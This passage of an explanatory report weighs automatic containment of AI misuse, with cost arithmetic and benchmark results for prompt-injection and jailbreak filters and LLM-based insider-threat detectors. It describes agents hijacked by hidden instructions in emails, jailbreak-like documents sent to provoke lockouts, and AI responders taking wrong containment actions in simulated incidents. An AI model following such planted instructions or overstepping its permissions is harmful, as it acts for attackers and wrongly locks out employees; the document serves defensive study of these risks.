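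Few human teams could match the software's response time of 128 seconds from the first alert. But the software did not stop the attack at the start. The user had opened the file before that alert, at some point between 08:30 and 09:22, and the second stage of the attack was already running when the alerts fired. The vendor also chose this success story for its own blog, where it has little reason to describe a case in which the software isolated an innocent user.

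Still, the general point about speed is sound. Microsoft says ransomware can encrypt a company's whole environment in under an hour. It also reports that in August 2023, Defender contained an account at a medical research lab after an attack that first showed signs at about 4 a.m. on a Friday. Many companies have nobody on duty at that hour, so a rule that requires approval would delay containment until someone was available.

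AI may also make intruders harder to remove by hand. Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes an attacker who used AI agents to set up overlapping ways back in through access keys, cloud identities and software-delivery systems. Unit 42 recommends synchronised containment. An analyst closing those routes one by one would leave the others open in the meantime.

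All of these cases involve intruders, however. In CSO Online's *Microsoft previews automatic device isolation in Defender for Endpoint* (2026), IT consultant Robert Enderle calls human response times effectively obsolete. That is plausible for ransomware or a hijacked agent that can send hundreds of emails, but wrong for an accountant typing one forbidden question after another.

Even a correct automatic response can cause trouble if nobody knows that software carried it out. The same CSO Online article recounts an incident from spring 2025 in which a user entered a password on a phishing site. Within minutes, Defender disabled the account, forced a password reset and restricted logins on several devices. The analysts saw restrictions appearing across the company, mistook them for a spreading attack and called in the security leadership. Microsoft tags such incidents "Attack Disruption" and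 puts a yellow banner on the incident page, but the banner helps only people looking at that page. A message to the on-call analyst and the affected user would have been more useful.

Much of the conflict between speed and approval disappears if software may impose only a short restriction and a person must approve anything longer. The QNET isolation had an automatic release for this reason. The short restriction pauses the attack while an analyst decides what to do. This works badly where even ten minutes of downtime is expensive, or where the analyst never responds and the attacker waits for the release. In those cases, a company still has to compare the damage from a missed attack with that from a wrongful lockout.

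### Keeping the evidence

In its framework, the Coalition for Secure AI asks responders to make forensic copies before containment. This matters more with AI systems than with most software because a model may answer the same prompt differently a second time, so investigators can't simply rerun it to find out what an attacker saw. The coalition therefore asks organisations to keep the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), the user's prompt, the settings and the raw response.

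Copying everything before containment is impractical while data is leaving the company, because copying a model or a large document database can take a long time. A prompt history is only text, though, so a playbook could usually save it in seconds and then suspend the session. Microsoft's guidance for Sentinel already includes retrieving that history, but the Coalition's prompt-injection playbook has no step for saving it before the suspension.

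Some containment measures destroy evidence. For assistants with memory, the Coalition suggests resetting the memory and purging the conversation history, among other measures. If hidden instructions are stored in that memory, purging it removes the danger but also probably the best record of how the attack worked. The framework calls for making copies first, but software that purges automatically will do so only if someone has written that step into the playbook.

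Enderle points out that isolating a computer over the network preserves its working memory, which pulling the power plug would wipe, and lets the security team keep examining the machine. Adaptive Protection can help with investigations of suspected insiders, since administrators can have it automatically retain high-risk users' data for longer. If an accountant reacts to a warning by deleting files, the company may still have them.

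### Lockouts that attackers provoke

An attacker can also trigger automatic containment on purpose to disable a company's own accounts. *Autonomous Defense Induced Disruption* (Enriquez, 2026) describes how an intruder could do this by deliberately behaving suspiciously. In a lab with 18 user accounts, Enriquez imitated a hands-on intruder across several of them until Defender's confidence passed its threshold. According to CSO Online, Defender disabled all 18, including the local domain administrator, and made the domain inaccessible. If the people authorized to reverse containment are locked out too, they can't sign in to restore access.

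The test shows that a series of individually reasonable lockouts can add up to a shutdown, and that the software had no effective limit to prevent it. However, the intruder needs a foothold inside the network to carry out the attack, and some of the accounts in the test really were behaving maliciously, so disabling those was the right response. A lab with 18 accounts is also a poor guide to a company with thousands.

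Johannes Ullrich is dean of research at the SANS Institute, the security training organisation that published the paper. He told CSO Online that if a company leaves such features unconfigured, attackers can slow its response by getting administrators' accounts disabled. Microsoft did not comment on the paper. It advised customers to keep attack disruption on and to exempt selected accounts where necessary.

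Exempting every administrator would be a mistake, because intruders want those accounts most. Enriquez calls for system-wide limits and for safeguards that take account of users' privileges. A company could exempt one or two emergency accounts, monitor them closely, and require a person's approval for further lockouts once the software has disabled, say, five accounts in an hour. An attacker could still lock out five people before that approval was required.

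With AI tools, an attacker may be able to trigger a lockout without first gaining access to the company's systems. The attacker could email the accountant a document containing text that resembles a jailbreak and wait for the accountant to paste it into an assistant. Under the Coalition's playbook, that would be enough to suspend the session, though this is a guess, since Enriquez's experiment involved user accounts and not prompts. A company can check it with one harmless test document.

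### Stopping an agent without locking out its user

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, proposed in October 2026 that companies treat advanced AI models as insider risks. Constantin (2026) reports in *Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised* that his reason is that anyone or anything capable, with access to important systems, can make mistakes or fall under an attacker's control, not that models are malicious. Nadella wants the controls on a model's access and actions to sit outside the model, and an authorised person to be able to pause or shut it down mid-task.

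Placing the controls outside the agent matters when it has read hidden instructions in an email and started following them. A company can't count on that agent to stop when asked, but revoking its credentials doesn't require its cooperation.

Many assistants work with their user's permissions, so the company may have to disable an accountant's account to stop the accountant's assistant. *Treat your AI models as insider risk* (Neely, 2026) reports that Nadella, speaking in Sydney in November, argued that every agent should have its own identity, permissions and audit trail. If the assistant had a separate identity, a playbook could suspend it without locking out the accountant, and the logs would show which of the two had acted.

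Nadella's emergency brake is meant for a person to use, so it lends little support to fully automatic suspension. Under the proposal, companies would also assume from the start that a model is compromised and contain it accordingly. In practice that means permanent limits, which reduce the need for a fast reaction. If an agent has no permission to email outsiders, the company doesn't need a playbook that can block such emails within 128 seconds. These limits also make the agent less useful, and Microsoft, which sells both agents and the tools for restraining them, doesn't estimate by how much.

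Some methods for human insiders don't transfer to agents. Purview, for example, begins scoring some employees when human resources enters a resignation date, which an agent never has. Stopping an agent mid-task can also leave the company unsure what the agent finished, whereas a locked-out accountant can usually work that out from memory. If the agent had paid 40 of 90 supplier invoices when someone stopped it, the company would need to know which 40. The tamper-proof, readable records of every meaningful action that Nadella demands would show this, provided the company keeps them where the agent cannot change them.

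## When automatic action pays

Automatic containment can cost a company less than waiting for an analyst, depending on how often its alerts are right and how expensive each mistake is. A short calculation using both shows that a good deal of automation that sounds sensible would cost more than waiting.

### Why a good filter can be wrong most of the time

Let *N* be the number of events in a day, such as prompts. The base rate, *r*, is the share of events that are harmful. The detection rate, *d*, is the share of harmful events that the software flags, and the false positive rate, *f*, is the share of harmless events that it flags.

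Of the *N* events, *rN* are harmful, so the software raises *drN* true alerts. The other (1 − *r*)*N* events are harmless, and it raises *f*(1 − *r*)*N* false alerts. Dividing the true alerts by all alerts gives the precision, and *N* cancels out:

precision = *dr* / (*dr* + *f*(1 − *r*))

This is a form of Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability given new evidence. When harmful events are rare, *r* is tiny and 1 − *r* is almost 1, so precision depends mainly on how *f* compares with *r*. The base-rate fallacy is judging an alert by the software's accuracy while ignoring how rare harmful events are.

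Stefan Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (1999) applies this argument to intrusion-detection software. Its example is a small site with a couple of dozen users, a million log records a day, and two intrusions a day that each leave traces in ten records, so one record in 50,000 is part of an intrusion. If the software flags every intrusion record and only one harmless record in 100,000, about 66% of its alarms are real. With a more realistic detection rate of 70%, 58% are real. If it flags one harmless record in 1,000, only about 2% of its alarms are real, even with perfect detection. A fuller version of the paper, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, appeared in 2000.

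Axelsson concluded that the false alarm rate, not the ability to recognise attacks, limits how useful such a system can be. Several detectors in the published tests of the time had false alarm rates ten to a thousand times too high for this hypothetical site. Axelsson acknowledged that the base rate was a guess, that the model treated all intrusions as alike, and that the result depends on what counts as one event. The last point still causes trouble, because a false positive rate per prompt is very different from one per user. Two decades later, Erbacher (2022) found in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* that the fallacy was still in effect and that there was little clear understanding of how low a "low" false alarm rate has to be.

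### A worked example

In this invented example, a company's staff send 200,000 prompts a day to an AI assistant, and two of them are malicious. A filter catches 90% of malicious prompts and flags 0.1% of harmless ones. Its vendor could fairly advertise it as 99.9% accurate on harmless prompts.

The filter raises about 1.8 true alerts and 200 false ones a day, so its precision is 0.9%. Catching every malicious prompt would raise precision only to 1%, while cutting the false positive rate to a tenth of its current level would raise it to about 8%.

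Suppose a second signal, such as a sign-in from an unfamiliar device, is present in half of the true alerts and 1% of the false ones.

| | Prompts a day | Flagged by the filter | Flagged, with the second signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 2 | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| Harmless | 199,998 | about 200 | about 2 |
| Precision | | 0.9% | 31% |

Requiring both signals makes an alert about 35 times as likely to be right. But the pair catches, on average, only 0.9 of the two malicious prompts, so more than half of the misuse goes uncontained unless an analyst finds it among the remaining alerts.

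False flags look worse when a company counts the people affected instead of the prompts. An innocent employee who sends 20 prompts a day sends about 400 in a working month. At a false positive rate of 0.1% per prompt, and assuming that errors fall at random, that employee has a 33% chance of being falsely flagged at least once in the month. If any flagged prompt raised an employee's insider risk level, the level would rise for about a third of innocent staff every month.

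In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) made the same calculation for a real prompt-injection filter. Its precision would be 89% if one prompt in ten were an attack, but only 7% if one in a thousand were. They describe the lower attack rate as the realistic one.

*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) does this for software that looks for AI agents acting on an attacker's instructions. With attacks in 2% of sessions, one detector's precision was 7.6%. It flagged 39% of harmless sessions that resembled attacks but only 12% of ordinary ones, so its precision could range from 3.9% to 11.7% depending on the mix of harmless sessions. *f* therefore depends partly on the workplace. A company with many security engineers, who regularly write about attacks, should expect a higher *f* than the vendor measured.

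### The break-even rule

An alert can be worth acting on even if it is probably false. Let *p* be the probability that an alert reflects real misuse (the precision for alerts of that kind). Let *B* be the harm the company prevents by acting now instead of after a review, and let *C* be the harm caused by a wrong restriction.

Immediate action saves *B* with probability *p* and costs *C* with probability 1 − *p*. Its average gain is *pB* − (1 − *p*)*C*. That is positive when *pB* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, and rearranging gives the rule:

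act automatically when *p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*)

With *B* at $5,000 and *C* at $500, the threshold is 500/5,500, or about 9%. Acting on the filter alone would save the invented company $9,000 a day but cost it $100,000 a day in wrong restrictions. Acting only when both signals are present would save $4,500 a day and cost $1,000. So automatic containment saves money when both signals are required, although about two of every three restrictions would fall on an innocent person.

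The rule comes from medicine, where doctors have to decide whether to treat a patient who may not be ill. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, trace it to Pauker and Kassirer and write it as 1/(1 + *B*/*H*), where *H* is the harm of needless treatment. Kohn (2009), in *Derivation of No Treat-Test and Test-Treat Probability Thresholds*, derives it in the equivalent form *C*/(*B* + *C*).

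Security researchers use it too, but the meaning of *B* can change. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) uses the cost of a missed attack in place of *B* to set its threshold for escalating an alert. That makes sense for deciding whether an analyst should look at an alert at all, but it would set the threshold for automatic containment too low, because an analyst would usually review the alert otherwise. Suppose a data theft would cost the company $50,000 if nobody noticed it, but an analyst would stop it after $5,000 of damage. Then *B* is $5,000. Using $50,000 would lower the threshold from 9% to 1%, and the filter that is wrong 99% of the time would almost meet the threshold for locking people out.

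There is also a lower threshold, below which a review costs more than it saves on average. If a review costs $50 and prevents the other $45,000 of damage when the misuse is real, it pays when *p* is above 0.11%. The company should log alerts below that level, send those between 0.11% and 9% to an analyst, and, for those above 9%, contain first and review afterwards. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) has the same structure, with one threshold for testing a patient and a higher one for treating without a test.

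The middle zone depends on having reviewers. *Fragility-aware Classification for Risk Characterization and Robust Learning* (2025) proves that the zone disappears if manual review costs too much, and the proof assumes that reviewers never make mistakes. In the invented company, the filter's 202 daily alerts would take about 50 hours to review at 15 minutes each. If the company has two analysts, they can't keep up, so the queue grows, real misuse runs longer before anyone sees it, and *B* rises. The formula then favours automation, but only because the filter is bad. Fixing the filter would be better than letting it disable accounts.

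### Milder actions and faster reviews

The threshold depends only on the ratio of *B* to *C*. A mild, reversible action lowers *C*, but it often lowers *B* too, because it hinders the attacker less. If an action does a tenth as much damage when it is wrong and prevents a tenth as much harm when it is right, the threshold stays at 9%.

Requiring a fresh sign-in does better. Suppose it costs $10 when it is wrong and averts an average of $1,500 in losses when it is right, because it stops many thieves with stolen sessions but no dishonest employees. Its threshold is then 0.7%, so it would just about pay on the filter's alerts alone. Disabling the account, with *B* at $5,000 and *C* at $500, has a threshold of 9%.

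The break-even rule compares a single action with waiting, so a company that can choose among several actions, from a warning to a disabled account, should also compare them with one another. Disabling the account is better than waiting once *p* passes 9%, but at 10% it gains only $50 on average, while requiring a fresh sign-in gains $141. Disabling becomes the better choice of the two at about 12%, when its extra benefit outweighs its extra cost.

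Faster human review lowers *B* because it leaves less harm for automation to prevent. If a theft causes $250 of damage a minute and an analyst responds in 20 minutes, *B* is $5,000. If the analyst responds in two minutes, *B* is $500 and the threshold rises from 9% to 50%. A quick analyst can also release an innocent employee sooner, which lowers *C*. If *C* fell to $100, the threshold would be about 17%, still well above 9%.

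These changes reverse at night. If nobody looks at alerts for eight hours, *B* grows to $120,000 and the threshold falls to 0.4%. Most office workers locked out at 3 a.m. will be asleep, which keeps *C* low. A company could reasonably let software disable accounts overnight and require approval during the day, although a hospital or a company with staff in several time zones could not. Faster review doesn't help with a single upload, which must either be held for review or allowed to leave.

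*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) reports a simulation of this trade-off, with 73 attack cases over two days. When a person reviewed every alert, the median time to containment was 28.7 minutes. When software acted on any alert that an AI model classified as malicious with at least 80% confidence, the median was 8.9 minutes. So *B* in this simulation is roughly the damage an attacker can do in 20 minutes. The software imposed 16 restrictions a day, two of them wrong. By the break-even rule, automatic action is worthwhile here unless a wrong restriction does more than seven times as much damage as an attacker would in those 20 minutes.

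However, the automatic policy contained only 17 attacks, against 32 for the human reviewers. It also let the model close alerts it classified as harmless, some of which were real attacks. A company can contain threats automatically without also closing alerts automatically. The paper recommends automatic action only for a narrow set of high-confidence cases where a mistake would have little effect.

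### When signals fail together

The increase from 0.9% to 31% in the worked example depends on the second signal appearing in only 1% of *false alerts*. A company is more likely to know how often the signal appears in all harmless activity. The two rates are the same only if the signals are independent, meaning that a harmless prompt that trips the filter is no more likely than any other to come with the second signal.

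The second signal will often be more likely to appear when the first filter has raised a false alert. Suppose it comes from another filter that reads the same text and makes some of the same mistakes, so that it flags 30% of the first filter's false alerts. That leaves about 60 false alerts and 0.9 true ones, a precision of 1.5%. If automatic action requires a precision of at least 9%, it is no longer worthwhile once the second signal appears in more than 4.5% of the false alerts. A company can check this by sampling a few hundred false alerts and counting how many also have the second signal.

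Shire and Kim tested filters on harmless prompts about security-related topics. One filter wrongly flagged 59% of the prompts that contained instruction-like phrases such as "act as a" and 25% of the rest. A filter built on a different model flagged 70% and 41%. The set was deliberately difficult, so these are not everyday error rates, but they suggest that two text filters will often fail on the same prompts. Sign-in records are a better addition to a text filter than a second text filter, because a prompt's wording doesn't affect them.

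In *Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems*, Ulvila and Gaffney (2003) calculated that two detectors that perform equally well would cut the expected cost to less than a third of the cost with one, provided that their errors were independent. They had in mind detectors that use completely different methods, not two copies of the same product, whose errors wouldn't be independent.

Ten alerts from one rule are usually weaker evidence than alerts from several different rules. Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, point out that a harmless misconfiguration can trigger one rule repeatedly, whereas a multi-step attack is more likely to trigger several. They tested counting different rules against counting all alerts on eight sets of alerts, scoring each method by the chance that it ranks a random true alert above a random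 false one. Within a one-hour window, counting different rules scored 0.87 on average and counting all alerts scored 0.72. An employer that adds up blocked prompts until a user reaches some total is using the weaker method.

### When nobody knows *p* or *B*

Many filters give a score between 0 and 1 that looks like a probability, but it can be a poor estimate of *p* in the rule. In Shire and Kim's test, one filter gave a score of 0.9 or more to about a third of the harmless prompts that resembled attacks. Even a score that matches the true frequencies in a test will be too high where attacks are rarer. Attacks made up 88% of the combined test set in *From Detection to Decision* (2026), which found no tested method fit to block prompts by itself at a low false positive rate. A score of 0.9 that was exactly right on that mix would correspond to a probability of about 1.2% in an office where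 one prompt in a hundred is an attack.

The probability also has to refer to the account or device that the software restricts, not to the incident as a whole, because a responder can correctly detect an attack and still lock out the wrong target. *OpenSec* (2026) tested AI models as incident responders in 40 simulated incidents each. When the models acted, they correctly identified the real threat, but GPT-5.2 also took at least one wrong containment action in 82.5% of the incidents, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 45%. Both models date from late 2025, and newer ones may show more restraint.

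*B* is harder to estimate than *p* because nobody sees the harm that a restriction prevented. Ulvila and Gaffney note that companies are reluctant to share their costs, and recommend that each organisation work out its own. *From Reconnaissance to Response* (2026) tries to do so with figures from a study of MGM Resorts, the casino company. It sets the cost of containment at $15 million and the expected loss at $92.58 million. It then divides the cost of containment by 74% of the expected loss to get a threshold of 21.9%, where 74% is the model's estimate of how easily an attacker could exploit the weakness. Halving the expected loss would double the threshold to 44%, so there is little value in reporting it to a tenth of a percent.

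Lee, Fan and colleagues, in *Toward Cost-Sensitive Modeling for Intrusion Detection and Response*, warn that putting a dollar figure on every factor is usually misleading, so they use rough relative scores. An attack that gains full control of a machine scores 100 for damage and 40 to 60 for the cost of responding. Responding to a simple network scan would cost more (5) than the damage (2), so they would only log it. They also suggest that wrongly blocking a legitimate user can do as much damage as a denial-of-service attack, which deliberately makes a system unavailable, since the user loses access either way.

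Rough scores are often enough. At a precision of 31%, automatic action is worthwhile as long as a wrong restriction does less than about 45% as much harm as a correct one prevents. Managers who couldn't agree on a value for *B* might well agree on whether that condition holds.

The formula also requires *B* to stay the same as *p* changes, a condition that Djulbegovic and colleagues stress for the medical version. This condition may well not hold for AI misuse. A curious employee who pastes in a famous jailbreak prompt triggers a very clear alert but poses little danger. A skilled thief is far more dangerous but triggers only a faint alert. If a company uses one average *B* for both, it will respond too harshly to the employee and too slowly to the thief.

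### Rare disasters and mass mistakes

An average loss of $5,000 can include very different individual losses. If waiting for a review costs $1,000 in 999 of every 1,000 real cases and $4 million in the remaining one, the average is almost exactly $5,000. But a company that has seen 200 real cases has an 82% chance of never having seen a $4 million loss, so it will probably estimate *B* at $1,000 and set its threshold at 33%. It would then not act on the two-signal alert, at 31%, even though the true average justifies acting.

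The opposite error is at least as easy to make, because anyone can imagine a loss large enough to justify any restriction. If *B* is $5 million for every account, the threshold is 0.01%, and by that calculation the company should let its filter lock out 200 innocent people a day. It is better to estimate *B* separately for different accounts, according to what each can reach. An account that can approve payments or export the whole customer database may deserve a very low threshold, but most accounts can't do either.

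The rule also treats *C* as the same for every mistake, as if wrong restrictions came one at a time. In Ulvila and Gaffney's model, if missing an intrusion is 500 times as bad as responding to a false alarm, the best policy is to treat every session as an intrusion once more than about 0.7% of them are. No employer could work like that, because a colleague can take calls for one salesperson who is locked out, but not when the whole sales department is.

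A faulty rule can lock out many users at once, because the same error applies to everyone. If a bad update made the hypothetical filter flag 5% of harmless prompts instead of 0.1%, it would raise about 10,000 false alerts in a day. At $500 each, they would cost about $5 million, and probably more because the lockouts would coincide. Mass lockouts have happened, so the calculation should include this risk even if the chance on any given day is tiny.

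A cap on automatic lockouts helps against attackers who provoke them and also limits the damage from a faulty rule. In the invented company, alerts with both signals come about three times a day, so a cap of ten a day would almost never block normal containment. If a rule were faulty, the software would stop after ten lockouts, which would cost about $5,000.

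## What controlled tests show about the detectors

The break-even rule is reliable only if the error rates a company puts into it are accurate. Controlled tests can supply those rates, but the same detector can appear excellent in one test and useless in another, depending on the inputs the testers chose.

None of these tests used an employer's records of how staff use AI. *Beyond AUROC* (2026), an evaluation of jailbreak detectors, came closest. It used ToxicChat and WildChat, two collections of conversations between chatbots and members of the public, as a stand-in for real traffic. People trying out a free chatbot probably write differently from accountants at work. In addition, software rather than people labeled which WildChat prompts were harmless.

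### Prompt filters on harmless text

The best-known filters wrongly flag few ordinary prompts. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) reports that Prompt Guard, Meta's filter for jailbreaks and injections, flagged 0.6% of a set of harmless prompts. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 2.2%, and Llama Guard 4, Meta's filter for harmful content, flagged 0.1%. In *HE-Guardrail* (2026), Llama Guard rejected 33 of 1,805 harmless prompts, or 1.8%. Even at a rate of 0.6%, the invented company with 200,000 prompts a day would get 1,200 false alerts from them.

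Harmless prompts that look like attacks are harder for detectors to classify. A filter might flag a request to ignore the blank rows in a spreadsheet, for example. *InjecGuard* (2024) built one standard set of these prompts, NotInject, by finding words that appear much more often in attacks than in normal prompts, removing the poor candidates, and having a language model write harmless prompts around the rest. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) ran newer filters on this set. One of them, Granite, wrongly flagged 1.8% of prompts with one such word and 10.6% of those with three. Each group has only 113 prompts, so the higher figure represents 12 mistakes. *SelfGrader* (2026) found that Prompt Guard flagged 2.5% of the prompts in OR-Bench, a set of harmless requests that sound harmful, but no school maths problems.

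AI agents also read text that no employee wrote, such as calendar entries and database records. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, tested fifteen downloadable filters on this kind of text. To be sure the text was harmless, Liu took it from two sets of simulated agent tasks, AgentDojo and τ-bench, which come with the correct sequence of actions for each task. Running those actions without any attack produced 339 tool outputs from AgentDojo and 1,533 from τ-bench.

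The filters' false positive rates on these outputs ranged from zero to over 90%. ProtectAI v2 flagged 1.2% of business emails, but 30% of AgentDojo outputs and 67% of τ-bench outputs. An agent usually needs several outputs to finish a task, so if every flag stopped the task, this filter would have stopped 69% of the harmless tasks in AgentDojo and 80% of those in τ-bench. Another filter, PIGuard, gave a score of 1.00 to a message that read "Password updated."

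| Filter | Easier harmless text | Harder harmless text | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard | School maths problems: 0% | Requests that sound harmful: 2.5% | *SelfGrader* |
| Llama Guard | All harmless prompts: 1.8% | Requests that sound harmful: 2.2% | *HE-Guardrail* |
| Llama Guard 4 | One attack-like word: 0% | Three attack-like words: 2.7% | *Safety Reconstructed* |
| Granite | One attack-like word: 1.8% | Three attack-like words: 10.6% | *Safety Reconstructed* |
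| ProtectAI v2 | Business emails: 1.2% | Records from a simulated shop and airline: 67% | Liu |

Some filters produced few false positives on both kinds of text. Prompt Guard 2, for example, flagged less than 1% of the outputs in each of Liu's two sets. A filter's false positive rate in one set predicted its rate in the other fairly well, so a company can get a fair idea of how often a filter will raise false alarms by testing it on harmless output from its own agents before switching it on.

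### Catching attacks without flagging everything

A filter with a low false positive rate is of little use if it misses the attacks, so Liu set each filter's threshold to flag 1% of the harmless text and then counted how many attacks it caught. PIGuard caught 95% of the attacks in BIPIA, a benchmark of instructions hidden in emails, tables and code, but only 2% of those in AgentDojo, one of two sets of agent tasks. Horizon-Labs was the best filter on both sets of agent tasks, catching 82% and 100% of the attacks, but it caught only 38% in BIPIA.

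Training data explains much of this. PIGuard's developers trained it on more than 1,100 BIPIA examples, which didn't include the attacks in the test but had the same layout. Its training data also included most of the attacks that Liu planted in τ-bench, but as short prompts, and PIGuard caught the planted attacks no more often than attacks it had never seen. So a vendor's benchmark score may mostly show that the benchmark resembles the training data.

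Even these detection rates are probably too high. Liu chose each threshold using the same harmless text used in the test, and tested a fixed set of attacks, whereas a real attacker can keep rewording. The test also left out commercial filters available only over the internet, so it can't show how well Copilot's filter works.

Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, found a similar problem with real office email. Fomin, who works at the security vendor Zenity, trained a classifier on 18 collections of text containing about 105,000 examples. One collection contained emails from Enron, the collapsed energy company. When the training data included some Enron emails, the classifier wrongly flagged 0.8% of the remaining Enron emails. When Fomin left Enron out of the training, it wrongly flagged 17.4%. A vendor's training data also lacks a new customer's emails, so the second figure is probably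 the better guide to how often a detector would wrongly flag them.

Fomin also tested existing filters. Prompt Guard 2 flagged 0.4% of harmless examples and caught 49% of jailbreaks and 37% of hidden instructions. Llama Guard caught 97% of openly harmful requests but only 29% of jailbreaks, with a false positive rate of 3%. If one prompt in a thousand were a jailbreak, about 11% of Prompt Guard 2's flags would be correct, by the precision formula. That is just above the 9% threshold for disabling an account in the earlier example, but the filter would still miss about half the jailbreaks. Most offices also probably see far fewer jailbreaks than one in a thousand prompts.

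Some companies use a general language model as the filter and ask it whether a text looks like an attack. Fomin tried four wordings of that question with one of Meta's Llama models, which detected between 11% and 93% of hidden instructions depending on the wording. The wording with the highest detection rate asked the model to judge as a security analyst, but the model then also flagged 91% of the harmless emails in BIPIA. Editing the question can therefore turn a filter that misses most attacks into one that blocks nearly all the company's email, so the wording needs the same testing as any other security rule.

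*BELLS-O* (2026) reports both missed attacks and false alarms on the same two sets of prompts. PIGuard and two versions of Prompt Guard caught less than 7% of attacks. Lakera Guard caught 92% and LLM Guard 52%, but these two flagged between 41% and 64% of the harmless prompts.

Filters of this quality may be good enough to block a single prompt, but they are poor grounds for suspending anyone. Even a successful jailbreak isn't always dangerous. In *Beyond AUROC*, researchers read 40 of the models' answers that an automated judge had marked as harmful, and only 3 met a stricter standard of actionable harm.

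### Insider-threat detectors on invented employees

Unlike prompt filters, which classify text, insider-threat analytics analyse a person's behaviour over days or weeks. Few companies will share records of real insiders, so researchers mostly use the CERT datasets, which are synthetic logs of sign-ins, file access, emails, web visits and removable devices. *Signal Decomposition Reveals Structure in Insider Threat Detection under Sparse Temporal Data* (Beadles and Cain, 2026) describes two versions, one with 70 malicious users out of 1,000 and the other with 99 out of 2,000. These proportions, 7% and about 5%, are probably much higher than at a real employer.

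Beadles and Cain use CERT to study how detectors behave but caution against treating it as a stand-in for a working company. Flynt (2026) adds in *OrgForge-IT* that the CERT datasets contain no records from central sign-in services and no scams in which one person tricks another. The datasets also predate modern language models and contain no AI prompts, so researchers can't use them to test whether adding signals from AI tools would help find insiders.

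Kausar, Muallem and colleagues (2026), in *A Hybrid Insider Threat Detection Framework*, tested a SIEM design on 252 CERT users over 501 days. Of the 76,622 user-days (one person's activity on one day), 966 were malicious, a rate of 1.3% that is probably far above that of any real employer. The study compared a simple scoring system with one that has an "evidence gate", which raises an alert only when a user's score is high and at least two kinds of evidence support it.

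The gate cut false alarms from 79.72 a day to 6.32 and raised the share of flagged users who were insiders from 33% to 58%. But it flagged only 81% of the insiders, while the simple system had flagged all of them at least once.

The 58% depends heavily on the share of insiders in this workforce. The published percentages fit 70 insiders among the 252 users, so more than a quarter of the staff were malicious. On that count, the gated system wrongly flagged 42 of the 182 innocent users, or 23%. If one employee in a hundred were an insider and the error rates stayed the same, only about 3% of the flagged employees would be insiders.

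The results for single days are worse. About 6% of the user-days that the gated system flagged were malicious, as calculated from the published scores. It caught about a fifth of all malicious user-days, whereas the simple system caught nearly three-quarters. The 6% is the more relevant figure because automatic containment acts on each day's alerts rather than on a verdict after 501 days. It is below the 9% threshold even in a company with many malicious insiders.

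CERT is a simulated dataset, though Kausar and colleagues describe it as real enterprise data. Their scores were lower on CERT than in their own simulation, and they take this as confirmation that real settings are harder. The comparison shows only that CERT is harder than their simulation.

In a simulation by Kausar and colleagues of 42 staff, 8 of them malicious, the gate cut false alerts from 33.7 per run to 0.2. But the average time from an insider's first malicious act to a confirmed alert rose from 20 steps to 53, because the system had to wait for more evidence. Kausar and colleagues suggest using quick blocks or extra sign-in checks for the most dangerous actions and leaving the slower, gated alerts to analysts. This fits the arithmetic, since mild responses can be worthwhile at a much lower precision than disabling an account.

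In one test, a phishing classifier trained on Enron email failed on 2,000 synthetic emails about running buildings and equipment. It flagged none of them at one threshold and all of them at a much lower one. Training on examples of the new kind of email fixed most of the problem, but those examples came from the same generator as the test emails.

### Language models as investigators

A company could instead give its logs to a language model and ask which entries look suspicious. Gelman, Hastings and Kenley tested this in *An Ethically Grounded LLM-Based Approach to Insider Threat Synthesis and Detection* (2025), using 385 synthetic log messages, four of which showed an insider threat. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and GPT-4o each caught all four in every run. Claude also flagged about 10% of the harmless messages and GPT-4o about 44%, so only 9% of Claude's flags and 2% of GPT-4o's were correct. On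 a separate set with no threats, Claude flagged 45 of 385 messages and GPT-4o flagged 177.

Both models are now old, and four threats are too few to measure detection with any confidence. Claude Sonnet 3.7 also generated the test logs, which may have given it an advantage. The researchers processed the logs in batches of 32, so neither model could follow one person's activity through the whole set.

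Flynt's OrgForge-IT tests models on a longer series of events. It simulates 51 days at a company and produces 2,904 records, 106 of which show misconduct by one of three employees. Ordinary software generates the events and stores the correct answers, and a language model writes only the text of messages, so the records can't contradict each other. Flynt tested ten models on the same data. Most wrongly flagged one of 48 innocent employees (about 2%) in the period before any misconduct began. Llama 3.3 70B flagged 39, although its final verdicts were as accurate as those of seven other models.

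In the most useful part of the test, a malicious employee, Jax, runs a phone scam on a colleague, Chris. Seventeen minutes after the call, someone signs in to Chris's account from an unfamiliar Mac at a home internet address. Chris is working normally that day on the usual devices. All ten models connected the call to the sign-in, but only Claude Opus 4.6 and Devstral 2 cleared Chris. The other eight rated Chris as suspicious or a likely threat.

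This is a single invented case, so it can't show how often models blame victims. But eight models made the same mistake, which is worrying because a company that trusted them would investigate Chris as an insider instead of treating the account as stolen.

Flynt also points out a weakness in rules that require two signals. Jordan, one of the three employees, carelessly puts a password into shared code and does nothing else unusual. A two-signal rule will never find Jordan, so the test needs a separate scan for leaked credentials. An employer that adopts an evidence gate to spare innocent staff would also need a separate rule for pasting a customer database into a public chatbot, because that too is a single act.

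### Ranking alerts by risk

Risk-based alerting ranks a company's existing alerts so that the riskiest come first. Uetz and colleagues collected reports from SOCs that had adopted it. One said the share of its alerts that were real rose from 7% to 33%, and another said its false positives fell from 78% to 48%. Two others reported cutting their alerts, one by 80% and the other by a factor of 800. These are anecdotes from organisations that were pleased enough with their results to report them. The figures also leave out how many real attacks the new rules hid, and without that number, a drop in alerts doesn't show that detection improved.

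To test the method properly, Uetz and colleagues turned the usual rules into five hypotheses about what makes an alert more likely to be real:

- **Severity:** the author of the detection rule rated it as more serious.
- **Accumulation:** many alerts concern the same computer or user within a short time.
- **Variety:** several different rules fire for the same computer or user.
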